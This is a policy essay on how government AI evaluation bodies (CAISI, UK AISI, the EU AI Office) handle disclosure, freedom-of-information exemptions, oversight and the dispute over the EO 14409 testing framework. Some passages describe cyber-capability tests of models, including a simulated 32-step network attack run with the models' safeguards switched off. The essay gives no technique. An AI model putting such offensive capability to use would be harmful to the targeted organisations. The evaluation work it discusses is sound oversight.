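Because CAISI and UK AISI test models with developers' consent, officials may worry that they would lose access if they published the terms. Developers do sometimes refuse access. In September 2026, Anthropic reportedly released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. According to the Financial Times, as relayed by TNW, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch.

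However, nothing in the case suggests that publishing the terms led Anthropic to withhold access. Anthropic had not explained its decision, and its published memorandum with the UK did not promise access. The company reportedly gave the model to comparable US organisations, and UK officials feared that American developers were becoming more protectionist. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson saying that UK AISI was still working closely with Anthropic. The case shows that voluntary access is fragile, but it is weak evidence for keeping the terms secret.

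Some evidence suggests that developers tolerate publicity. Google signed a memorandum with the UK, and Anthropic signed memoranda with the UK and Australia that both governments published. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the UK AI Security Institute welcomed accounts by Anthropic and OpenAI of their voluntary work with the institute. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies also signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls in September 2026.

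Most of these documents are general, and a company might be willing to publish statements of intent but not terms that give it a veto. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a better test because it contains detailed commitments on evaluating and reporting risks. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the published text in 2025. But a binding law backs the code, which gave companies a reason to sign that UK AISI can't offer.

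In the United States, developers may also be less free to withdraw than the word "voluntary" suggests. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. The Center for American Progress concluded that the framework is voluntary in name only. A Lawfare article attributes the pressure to procurement, because the government can make participation a condition of its contracts.

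If these analyses are right, few companies would abandon American testing because of a published retention period. A reluctant company could still cooperate badly, for example by handing over a model late or with its safeguards on. The objection is stronger for UK AISI, which has much less leverage.

A body can reduce the risk by asking every developer to accept the same main text. If it published only one company's terms, that company might fear that rivals were getting a better deal. The body could also invite comments on a draft and apply the new terms only to future or renewed agreements. CAISI has already renegotiated its 2024 agreements, so this seems practical. If a body promised confidentiality in an existing agreement, it should ask the developer before publishing anything.

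Clear public terms might even attract some developers. According to Mitchell, some people in the industry felt after the August briefing that they had received little guidance on how the framework would work, and companies that weren't invited knew even less.

Some companies might still refuse to take part unless they can block a report. An evaluation body could reasonably accept that condition to get a test the government needs, since officials can act on a result that the public never sees. It should then state in every report on that company's models that the company could have blocked publication.

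## Deciding what to withhold

An evaluation body that publishes its rules and agreements still has to withhold some material. Officials face the same choice whenever somebody requests a record under a freedom of information law. They often release or withhold whole documents. A 40-page evaluation file may contain only one page that would help an attacker, and if officials withhold the entire file, the public loses access to 39 pages that could have been released safely.

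Some decisions to withhold cover many files at once. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised a reported instruction to CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments. Such a broad instruction does not allow CAISI to decide what to withhold based on which findings would do harm.

### A procedure for one record

An official can work through a record in five steps:

1. Split it into parts, usually paragraphs or table rows, that each contain one kind of information.
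2. For each part, write down who could do what with it and who would suffer.
3. Check that this harm is likely, and that it would come from this part and not from something already public.
4. Release every part that fails the check in step 3, and mark where text is missing and why.
5. Give each withheld part a date or event after which somebody will look at it again.

The second step takes the most work. Nobody can test the claim "Disclosure would harm national security," because it doesn't specify an attacker or an act. But an engineer can confirm a specific claim, such as "A criminal could use this command to take over any hospital that hasn't updated its scheduling software." The specific claim also helps set a review date, because most of the danger passes once hospitals install the update.

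The table applies the steps to an invented report on a cyber evaluation.

| Part of the report | Harm from release | Likely and specific? | Decision | Look again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working attack on a real program | Criminals could use it | Yes | Withhold | 90 days after the fix |
| Model's score on 60 tasks | Rivals learn how good an unreleased model is | Yes, until release | Withhold for now | On release day |
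| Developer's account of its filters | Users could get round them | Yes | Withhold | When the developer replaces them |
| Programmer's name in a transcript | Unwanted attention | Yes | Withhold the name, publish the number of people named | At the deletion date |
| Staff hours spent on the test | None that anyone can name | No | Release | – |
| Rule for deleting transcripts | "Could assist adversaries" | No | Release | – |

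Officials have a reason to withhold too much, because a leak is far more likely to end their careers than an unnecessary redaction is. A second reader who took no part in the evaluation could catch some of the unnecessary redactions.

### The American grounds

Four of the nine exemptions in the US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) matter most for evaluation records. Exemption 1 covers national defence and foreign policy secrets, but only if officials have properly classified them under an executive order. A judge may read the record in private to check this. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute requires or allows an agency to keep secret.

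FOIA's Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. Until 2019, agencies often had to show that release would hurt a company's competitive position. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader*, as FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4* explains, so whether a company ordinarily keeps the information private now matters much more.

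Exemption 5 covers internal government communications, including drafts, legal advice and some communications with the president's advisers. Its protection for officials' deliberations does not apply to records that are at least 25 years old when requested. Congress added this limit in 2016, according to *Freedom of Information Act*, a survey of that year's amendments.

Even when an exemption applies, an agency may withhold information only if it reasonably foresees harm to an interest that the exemption protects, or if a law prohibits disclosure. The foreseeable harm test began as a policy of Attorney General Janet Reno in 1993, and the Department of Justice's *Applying the "Forseeable Harm" Standard Under Exemption Five* (1994) explained how agencies should apply it to internal documents. Later administrations dropped and revived it. The 2016 amendments made it law, according to a memo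 from the Department of the Interior.

FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* quotes a court ruling that required "a more particularized inquiry into what sort of foreseeable harm" disclosure would cause. It also records that in 2022 Attorney General Merrick Garland told agencies to address the foreseeable harm test in their final letters to requesters. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD, 2026) reports that its letters confirm it considered foreseeable harm. An agency can easily add that confirmation to any letter, and a requester learns more from a description of the harm.

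The test also restores part of what *Argus Leader* removed. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an agency using Exemption 4 must foresee harm to the company's commercial or financial interests. An agency has a much easier case under Exemption 3, because it does not need to show harm if a statute prohibits disclosure of the record.

The law also requires an agency to consider partial disclosure whenever it cannot release a record in full, and to take reasonable steps to separate and release the parts that are not exempt. *Foreseeable Harm* (Holzerland and Mulvey, 2024) sets out this wording for a training workshop. If an agency removes personal details from a policy or staff manual that it publishes, the Act requires it to justify the deletion in writing and normally to show how much it removed (text of the Act, GovInfo).

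In a lawsuit, the agency usually explains its decisions in a Vaughn index, a list that describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it. The name comes from *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 case. Without the index, a requester would have to argue about documents that only the agency has read.

Research agreements have their own rules. CAISI's agreement with OpenMined is a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract that federal laboratories use with outside partners. According to a summary on Midpage of a court dispute over CRADAs, the government may not release a partner's own confidential information, but it may choose to protect comparable agency-produced information for up to five years. NIST mentions the same five-year limit to prospective partners. The Department of Energy's *Interim General Guidance Regarding Up to Thirty Year Protected CRADA Information*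 explains that Congress has since allowed up to 30 years for some information, such as information about nuclear technology that takes a long time to reach the market.

It is unclear whether CAISI's testing agreements with developers are also CRADAs. If they are, CAISI could perhaps have kept some results of its late-2024 test of OpenAI's o1 secret for five years, until late 2029, when few people would still have a commercial interest in them. Five years is the maximum, so CAISI could promise to review what it withholds when the model is released and every six months afterwards.

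The template for these agreements also affects what material will be left to request. Under the version from NIST (2018), the partner marks its proprietary information and gives NIST only what the research plan requires. When the agreement ends, NIST must return or destroy the partner's material unless the two sides agree otherwise in writing. NIST may therefore no longer have the material if a requester waits for the secrecy to expire.

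### The British and European tests

UK AISI is part of a government department, so the Freedom of Information Act 2000 covers it. Some of the Act's exemptions are absolute, but most are "qualified", which means that officials must also apply a public interest test. They may withhold the information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

In *Hogan v Information Commissioner* (2006), a tribunal set out how to assess harm for exemptions that depend on it. The authority identifies the interest at stake, shows that release would cause it real damage, and then decides how likely the damage is. This is close to steps two and three of the procedure.

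The absolute exemption in section 23 could exempt much of AISI's work from disclosure. It covers information that came from, or relates to, bodies such as MI5 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and officials don't have to show that disclosure would cause harm. A paper on AI and cyberattacks written with one of these bodies might be exempt even if it contained nothing dangerous. Section 24 covers other national security information, but officials must apply the public interest test before withholding it.

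Developers might rely on section 41, which protects information that a public body obtained in confidence. But in a 2006 case about Ryanair's deal with a council-owned airport in Derry, a tribunal held that the council had not "obtained" the signed agreement from Ryanair, because the two had negotiated it. By the same reasoning, section 41 probably would not cover the main terms of an access agreement, but it could cover a technical annex written by the developer.

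Under the EU's Regulation 1049/2001, the Commission must refuse access to a document if release would undermine public security, defence, international relations or personal privacy, and no public interest can override these grounds. It must also refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. In *Sweden and Turco v Council* (2008), the Court of Justice held that the risk must be reasonably foreseeable and "not purely hypothetical". If an exception covers only part of a document, the Commission must release the rest. An exception lasts only as long as the content justifies it, normally for no more than 30 years.

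| Reason for secrecy | United States | United Kingdom | EU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National security | Exemption 1, if properly classified | Section 23: absolute; section 24: public interest test | No public interest override |
| Companies' secrets | Exemption 4, plus foreseeable harm | Section 43: public interest test; section 41: confidences | Override possible |
| Drafts and legal advice | Exemption 5, plus foreseeable harm | Sections 35 and 42: public interest test | Override possible |
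| Unfinished research or investigations | Research agreements: up to five years for most agency results | Section 22A, for research awaiting publication: public interest test | Override possible for investigations |

US law has no general public interest test for the withholding grounds in its column. A US judge cannot order a record's release solely because the public badly needs it, whereas the UK's Information Commissioner often can.

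In 2025 the department that then ran UK AISI released records of the technology secretary's conversations with ChatGPT to New Scientist. This suggests that transcripts of conversations with an AI model can be official records open to requests under these rules, although evaluation transcripts would raise more security and commercial objections.

iBorderCtrl was an AI research project that tested software meant to detect lies by travellers at borders. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's research agency for the project's documents, including its ethical and legal assessments. In 2021 the EU's General Court allowed the agency to withhold passages that revealed the companies' methods, but annulled its refusal to release passages that did not. Breyer appealed, arguing that the public needed to debate the technology while the research was under way, and lost in 2023.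 An EU AI Office report could well follow the same rule, withholding passages that reveal companies' methods and publishing the others.

The AI Office might also argue for broader secrecy. EU courts let the Commission presume that entire files from some proceedings, such as competition investigations, are confidential. If the courts extended this presumption to evaluations under the AI Act, officials could refuse to release a whole file without reviewing each part, and the requester would have to rebut the presumption.

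### The lawsuit over the EO 14409 framework

*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director* is the most direct test so far of what the US government may withhold about model reviews. On 7 August 2026 the nonprofit sent nearly identical requests to ONCD, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) asks for the framework's text, participants and legal authority. It also asks for similar records about GOLD EAGLE, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the White House launched in July under the same order. If the agencies withhold a record, the request asks them to release any separable parts and state what proportion of the record is exempt.

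ONCD replied on 17 August that limited resources would delay its answer beyond 20 days, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The nonprofit appealed two days later and sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's proposed court order (2026) would give the agencies until 15 September to finish searching and until 30 September to hand over the records with a Vaughn index.

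In its complaint, Protect Democracy left out the classified benchmarks and thresholds and asked for what it called the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture". This made it harder for the government to argue that release would expose its tests.

The science office soon produced 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had redacted nearly everything. Readers could see little except that science adviser Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions, so page counts are a poor measure of openness.

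On 15 September the two sides told the court that the nonprofit had narrowed its request to the framework's text, GOLD EAGLE's terms for companies, documents identifying the trusted partners, and records of the legal authority for both schemes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached in September. Protect Democracy's lawyer had told Marcus that she expected an agreement on "a production schedule", so it may have covered only scope and timing. If so, the government could keep to it and still claim exemptions.

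The refusal of 30 October, which covered all 30 records and 60 pages, came 12 weeks after the request. Writing for all four agencies, ONCD stated in its letter that it could not reasonably separate any part for release. Bot Mutiny describes the accompanying index:

| Records | Pages | Dates in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
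| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 27 emails and one letter to AI labs, naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

No record in the index matches the request for GOLD EAGLE's terms. Either the agencies have no such document, or their search missed it. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November, and the press does not appear to have reported one since. A judge may therefore still accept or reject the government's grounds for withholding records.

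### Applying the procedure to the 30 records

The government's strongest case for withholding is the draft executive order. President Trump signed the final version nine days after the date on the draft, and the index describes discussion of authorities between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If lawyers expect the public to read their doubts, they may stop putting them in writing. Releasing only the passages that were kept in the signed order would also let readers work out where officials had changed their minds.

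But the government also cites this draft as its record of the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE, so the public is not told which law they rest on. FOIA does not require an agency to write a new document, so the nonprofit may have no legal remedy. The government could still name the statute or constitutional power in one sentence without revealing its lawyers' advice. As for a review date, the protection for deliberations expires in May 2051, but the separate protection for legal advice does not expire.

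The 28 communications about trusted partners need to be split more carefully. The government says it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. If the names were published, a hostile intelligence service could pick the partner with the weakest security and try to steal access to the model, and a competing lab would learn whom to approach with an offer. Both harms are specific, and both are fairly likely before the model's general release.

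Neither harm justifies withholding all 46 pages. Officials could probably release the dates, the agency that approved each request and the number of partners. They would have to be careful with further details. If a lab's 12 partners were eight banks, three hospital groups and one operator of nuclear power stations, a table by sector might identify the operator. Reporting "eight banks and four others" would be safer. The security harm shrinks once any customer can buy the model, so general release is a natural time for officials to review what they withheld and ask each partner whether it still objects.

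Exemption 4 may not cover the government's own decisions. In *Bloomberg v. Board of Governors* (2010), a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Reserve could not use it to hide which banks had received emergency loans, because the Fed had not obtained information about its own lending from anyone else. The same reasoning could apply to the government's decision to clear some of the customers on a list submitted by a lab. The ruling does not bind the court in Washington, however, and the government can reply that disclosing its approvals would reveal part of the original lists.

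The earliest communication is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework, so officials seem to have been clearing partners before they had finished the rules. Anyone checking for favouritism would want to know what criteria they used in those weeks.

Withholding the entire seven-page framework is the hardest refusal to justify. Parts of it may be dangerous to publish, such as the threshold for a covered model or details of how agencies store one. Clauses on how long the review lasts or how a developer can contest a decision are much less likely to help an attacker. Any sentence that repeats the published executive order should also be safe.

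Exemption 3 looks weak here, although it would spare the government from showing that disclosure would cause harm. The government cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies and agencies share under the Act. These terms cover things like signs of an attack and methods of blocking one, but they don't obviously cover the government's rules for reviewing models or a customer's name.

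Whether Exemption 5 applies depends on whether the text was final. The exemption generally protects the discussion before a decision, but the Supreme Court has long held that agencies cannot use it to keep their working law secret. An official told Axios on 3 August that the framework was complete, but according to Mitchell, officials have also defended its secrecy by calling it an evolving document. If the July text was one version among several, the government has a better argument for withholding it.

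Sharing the text with companies also makes it harder to invoke Exemption 5, which covers communications within or between agencies. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001) that the exemption did not cover papers exchanged with outside groups pursuing their own interests. The labs had an interest in a framework for reviewing their models, and Axios reported that they sent back edits to a draft. But companies had to rely largely on memory afterwards, which suggests that the White House controlled copies of the final text.

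The government also claims a privilege for presidential communications. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request for the framework, argued in Mitchell's article that ONCD and the agencies carrying out the framework have no executive privilege. This is probably too simple, because an agency can hold a document that the privilege protects. A closer precedent is *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), in which a judge of the same Washington court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid. She found that officials had distributed the directive widely as policy, and she warned against governing by "secret law".

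### Was the framework classified?

That precedent is much less useful to Protect Democracy if the framework is classified. In the October letter, ONCD said that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage" to national security. Yet in August, when asked about the framework, a White House official had said that the government need not broadcast unclassified things to everyone.

The remark implies, but does not state, that the framework was unclassified. The executive order also suggests this, because it classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, as Axios noted at the time. This is good evidence of how officials saw the text in early August, though the order does not prevent someone from classifying the framework later.

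Officials may have classified the seven pages after receiving the request for them. Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which sets the general rules on classification, allows this if the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official directs or takes part in the decision and considers each document separately. The order also forbids classifying a document to avoid embarrassment. Alternatively, the pages may combine unclassified rules with a few classified details. The government would then have to explain why it could not remove those details. Or the official in August may have spoken imprecisely.

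A few facts would help a judge choose between these explanations: the date of classification, the level, the name or position of the person who decided, and the date the secrecy ends. Officials normally mark these on the document itself. A judge cannot infer the level from the phrase "grave damage", because the 2009 order uses "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The government could disclose the markings without disclosing any of the rules.

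If the text was already classified when officials went through it with companies on 4 August, everyone in the room needed permission to see classified information. If it was not, the government would have to explain what made it dangerous later. A new threat or a newly added passage could be a good explanation. Judges usually defer to officials' predictions about national security, but a judge would need only a few minutes to read seven pages in private.

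### A secret process with published rules

The US government has published the rules of another process whose subject matter is highly secret. Officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which dates from 2010, to decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw in its software or keep it secret for use in spying or law enforcement. The policy was secret until the EFF sued under FOIA in 2014 and obtained a redacted copy. In November 2017, six months after the WannaCry attack used the NSA's EternalBlue exploit to disable computers around the world, the White House published an unclassified charter.

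The charter names the agencies on the review board and gives the NSA the job of running its secretariat. Once an agency submits a flaw, the secretariat has one business day to notify the others, which then have five to say whether they have an interest in it. The charter also lists what the agencies must weigh, such as how many people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, and how much intelligence it could yield. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must reconsider the decision every year. The secretariat also writes an annual report with an unclassified summary.

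None of this reveals to an attacker which flaws the government holds. The charter shows that officials can publish a secret body's membership, deadlines and criteria while withholding every individual case. De Mooy asks for much the same information about the EO 14409 framework.

The comparison is limited because the software flaws are mostly the government's own secrets, whereas a model review depends on a company handing over its most valuable product. Developers could also game a published threshold, while a software manufacturer gains little by reading the charter. These differences are reasons to withhold the thresholds and the developers' information, but weaker reasons to withhold deadlines or the names of the agencies in charge.

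Published rules can also leave much of a process hidden. The charter has a classified annex, and it exempts some flaws because of sensitive operations or agreements with partners. The government has reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but it has not reported how many it kept secret. A reader who knows the procedure therefore can't tell whether the board leans towards disclosure or secrecy.

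### Layered disclosure

Some records are too dangerous to publish, but important enough that people outside the agency should read them. For example, an evaluation body might find that an unreleased model can attack software used in hospitals. In layered disclosure, the public receives a summary, overseers receive more detail, and inspectors with security clearance can examine the full record.

| Reader | What they receive | What they can check |
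| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | The month, the number of serious findings, and whether the body warned the software's manufacturer | Whether the body reports on time and follows its own rules |
| Overseers | The model, the developer, the product affected and the reasons for withholding each part | Whether the public summary is fair and the reasons make sense |
| Cleared inspectors | Transcripts, the attack itself and the access logs | Whether the summaries match the evidence |

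The arrangement works only if the inspectors have the right to say publicly whether a summary is accurate or misleading, without revealing the material it summarizes. An overseer who cannot do this gives the public very little protection. When James Clapper gave the Senate a false answer about the NSA's data collection, Senator Ron Wyden already knew it was wrong but could not say why, because the facts were classified.

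A body can also make later changes to the full record detectable. On the day it completes the record, it adds a long random number to the file, computes a digital fingerprint of the result and publishes the fingerprint. The random number stops outsiders from guessing a short entry, such as "pass" or "fail", and testing the guess against the fingerprint. If the body releases the file ten years later, anyone can recompute the fingerprint to check whether the file has changed. The fingerprint doesn't show that the original record was truthful, so the inspectors still have to compare the record with the transcripts and logs.

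Layering takes time and cleared staff, and each additional reader could leak the material. A body with a small budget might reserve the full arrangement for serious incidents and disputed refusals, and let inspectors choose a few other records at random.

A layered approach would suit the EO 14409 framework, since Axios reported that the White House planned to give details only to participating companies. The public would get the procedural rules and the number of trusted partners. A congressional committee would get the partners' names and the reasons for choosing them, and cleared inspectors would get the thresholds and access logs. The committee could then check for favouritism in the choice of partners while the labs' customer lists stayed confidential.

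## Naming the overseers and reporting to them and the public

Layered disclosure depends on overseers reading the records. An evaluation body can truthfully say it is "subject to oversight" by several auditors and committees even if none of them has ever opened one of its files. The evaluation body should therefore publish what each overseer has done as well as what each is allowed to do.

### What to publish about each overseer

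The body should name each overseer and explain who can dismiss its head, which records it may see and how often it looks. It should then add what the overseer last found and what the body changed as a result. An invented entry for CAISI might read:

"The Commerce Department's inspector general may read all our records. In March her staff checked the 15 accounts that can open transcripts and found three still active after their end dates. We closed them on 2 April."

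A journalist who read this could ask a year later whether it had happened again. An entry such as "The inspector general has never examined our evaluation data" would also be useful, because a congressional committee would then know where to send auditors.

The power to dismiss overseers matters because it affects how much they risk by publishing bad news. Inspectors general are auditors inside US federal agencies who must by law report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the legally required notice. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

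The entry should also state whether the overseer reads original records or only summaries. The court that supervised the NSA's phone records programme relied on the NSA's own descriptions of how its staff searched the records, and those descriptions were wrong.

### Who can examine the three bodies

| Body | Overseer | Independence | Powers | Most relevant published work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
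| CAISI | Commerce's inspector general | President appoints and can dismiss | Reads department records; recommends | Yearly reviews of the department's computer security |
| CAISI | Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Works for Congress | Reads agency records; recommends | 2024 check on agencies' progress with a presidential AI order |
| CAISI | Congressional committees | Elected politicians | Can subpoena records and cut funding | 2023 letter about the institute's research grants |
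| CAISI | Commerce and NIST privacy officers | Work for the organisations they check | Review privacy documents | Assessments of other NIST systems |
| UK AISI | Information Commissioner | Independent of ministers | Can order audits and issue fines, for personal data only | 2017 finding against the Royal Free |
| UK AISI | National Audit Office | Reports to Parliament | Reads departments' records; recommends | 2025 report on government cyber security |
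| UK AISI | House of Commons committees | Elected politicians | Question ministers and officials | 2024 questions about access to models |
| EU AI Office | European Data Protection Supervisor | Parliament and member states appoint | Can give binding orders, for personal data only | 2024 order on the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 |
| EU AI Office | European Ombudsman | Parliament elects | Inspects files; recommends | 2022 finding on the Commission president's text messages |
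| EU AI Office | European Court of Auditors | Member states nominate the auditors | Audits EU spending; recommends | 2024 report on AI investment |

None of this work examined how an evaluation body handles its data, and no public audit on that subject appears to exist for CAISI, UK AISI or the EU AI Office. This is partly because the bodies and the Commission's enforcement powers are new. An audit may also exist but be classified.

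In the United States, the Commerce Department inspector general's yearly security review is probably the existing check most likely to cover CAISI's computers. But the auditors test a sample of the department's systems, and the sample may never have included CAISI's. A congressional committee chair could get more specific information by asking the GAO to audit CAISI's access logs and deletions.

In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST to ask how the new institute would choose the outside research groups it planned to fund and judge the quality of their work. The letter wasn't about test data, but it shows that a congressional committee can take an interest in the institute's procedures.

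In May 2024, the House of Commons science committee asked the government to name the models UK AISI had tested and those it had failed to get, because the committee had heard that some developers were not giving the institute access before release. It also asked whether any developer had refused to make a change. The answers would have been a useful public record, but in January 2026 a minister still declined to give a running commentary on which models the institute was testing.

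UK AISI's move to the Cabinet Office has made it less clear which committee should question it next. The Commons committee that normally examines the Cabinet Office specialises in public administration, not science. UK AISI could clear this up by naming the responsible committee on its website.

Outside researchers also assess UK AISI. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, the Ada Lovelace Institute recently praised AISI's "world-leading work", and governments and companies depend on AISI's evaluations of more than 30 advanced models. Independent research bodies can judge the quality of published evaluations but have no right to inspect access logs.

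The European Data Protection Supervisor has made the European Commission change how it handles personal data. In March 2024 the Supervisor found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection law, partly because the Commission had not specified clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and for what purposes. The Supervisor ordered changes and closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission had made them. It could also ask which personal data the EU AI Office collects in an evaluation.

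The Ombudsman has weaker powers. In January 2022 she found maladministration in how the Commission had handled a request for its president's text messages with the head of Pfizer, but she could not force officials to search for them.

The British and European data regulators can act only on personal data, so the theft of a login might be left to auditors, who have other priorities. Still, the National Audit Office has shown how to report the extent of security problems without listing weaknesses for attackers to exploit. In January 2025 it disclosed that independent assessors had found significant gaps in the security of 58 critical government computer systems.

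### Testing shared with intelligence agencies

Finding the right overseer is harder when several agencies test a model together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members of the TRAINS Taskforce, which the institute chairs. They included the Defense Department and its NSA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. The members share technical infrastructure and run joint tests.

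Suppose CAISI sends transcripts to the NSA and an Energy Department laboratory. Commerce's inspector general can check what CAISI sent, but the inspectors general of the NSA and the Energy Department are mainly responsible for checking what happened next. Each inspector general could carefully audit one agency without noticing that the three copies had different deletion dates. CAISI should therefore name the overseer of every agency that receives a copy.

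The NSA's inspector general is the most obvious overseer for the agency's part of the EO 14409 framework, and publishes unclassified summaries of its work twice a year. The House and Senate intelligence committees can question the agency in secret. By law, the government must keep them informed of "intelligence activities", but it is unclear whether this covers testing an American company's model for hacking skill. Officials could instead treat the testing as part of the NSA's mission to defend computer networks. The armed services committees also oversee the agency.

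The GAO has less power here because it cannot sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. The secret court that approves surveillance would not normally have a role, because testing a model does not require a surveillance order.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which privacy advocates might expect to step in, may lack the quorum it needs to open a major new review. This independent agency reviewed the NSA's phone records programme after the Snowden leaks. A quorum is three members, and in January 2025 President Trump removed three, leaving one. It is unclear whether the board has regained a quorum since.

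Even a full board might lack authority over some tests, because its statutory job is to review government action against terrorism. A test of whether a model could help terrorists make a biological weapon would arguably qualify, but a test of whether it could find flaws in banking software might not.

Another law fills a small part of the gap by requiring the NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security each to have a privacy and civil liberties officer who reports to Congress twice a year on reviews and complaints. This covers the agencies that run the EO 14409 framework, but the law does not list the Commerce Department. CAISI could voluntarily count its complaints in the same way.

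The White House is a harder case because it has no inspector general. ABC News reported that critics worried CAISI's informal reporting line to a White House office could politicise its decisions, or let officials alter or mute its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought the president's attention might bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen. Commerce's inspector general could still read CAISI's emails, but probably could not investigate inside the White House to find out why someone there gave an instruction, a problem that has already come up.

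### The halt to CAISI's public reports

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed EO 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's story, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those officials. The officials were increasingly concerned that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

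The Journal's sources also described a dispute over responsibilities, with some officials thinking that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The instruction might therefore have been about security, control of the results, or both. The government does not appear to have published the instruction, so outsiders do not know its exact scope or when it ends.

Before the halt, CAISI had published little about American models for some time. The joint British and American report on OpenAI's o1 dates from December 2024. Over the next year and a half, CAISI's reports on named models were mostly about Chinese ones: DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking a couple of months later, and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model when it was released.

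Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and science adviser Michael Kratsios on 26 June (Budd, 2026). He supported the administration's work on security and praised the NSA's expertise, but argued that public findings help researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the two officials to let CAISI do its job alongside other agencies and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published". He copied the letter to the NSA's director, the White House chief of staff and three cabinet secretaries.

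Four days later, the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presented the letter as a call to resume publication, which is firmer than the letter itself. Budd set no deadline and asked no questions, so the officials could ignore the letter without refusing to answer anything. It would have been more useful to ask who gave the instruction, when they gave it, which reports it covered and when it would expire. There appears to be no public reply.

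CAISI was publishing again by mid-July. On 17 July it posted its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model of that kind when it came out, with cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On 23 July CAISI published a joint assessment with the UK of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and it later posted a notice on GLM-5.3.

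The first of these reports came three weeks after Budd's letter but may have been unrelated to it. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI finished testing on 8 July. The 11-week gap in published evaluations, from 1 May to 17 July, was probably shorter than the gap before DeepSeek V4 Pro, so someone who looked only at the dates might not have noticed a halt.

ABC News nevertheless reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had started asking why. But NIST's list of the centre's news since the halt includes the three reports on Chinese models, guidance on handling incidents during testing, and the draft guide to measuring uplift. It includes no report devoted to an American model. The list is incomplete, since Kimi K2 Thinking doesn't appear in it, but it suggests that the halt has continued only for American models.

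CAISI does have results for those models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards. The two most reliable models completed the whole attack in six and seven of ten attempts, but the text doesn't name them. American models therefore appear mainly as a comparison for Chinese ones.

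This makes the national security reason harder to assess. UK AISI and CAISI disclosed that Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts and its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits. The developer was about to let anyone download the model, so a criminal could have learned something useful from the assessment. If officials accepted that risk to warn potential users, they could presumably accept it for some reports on American models, whose public versions have stronger safeguards.

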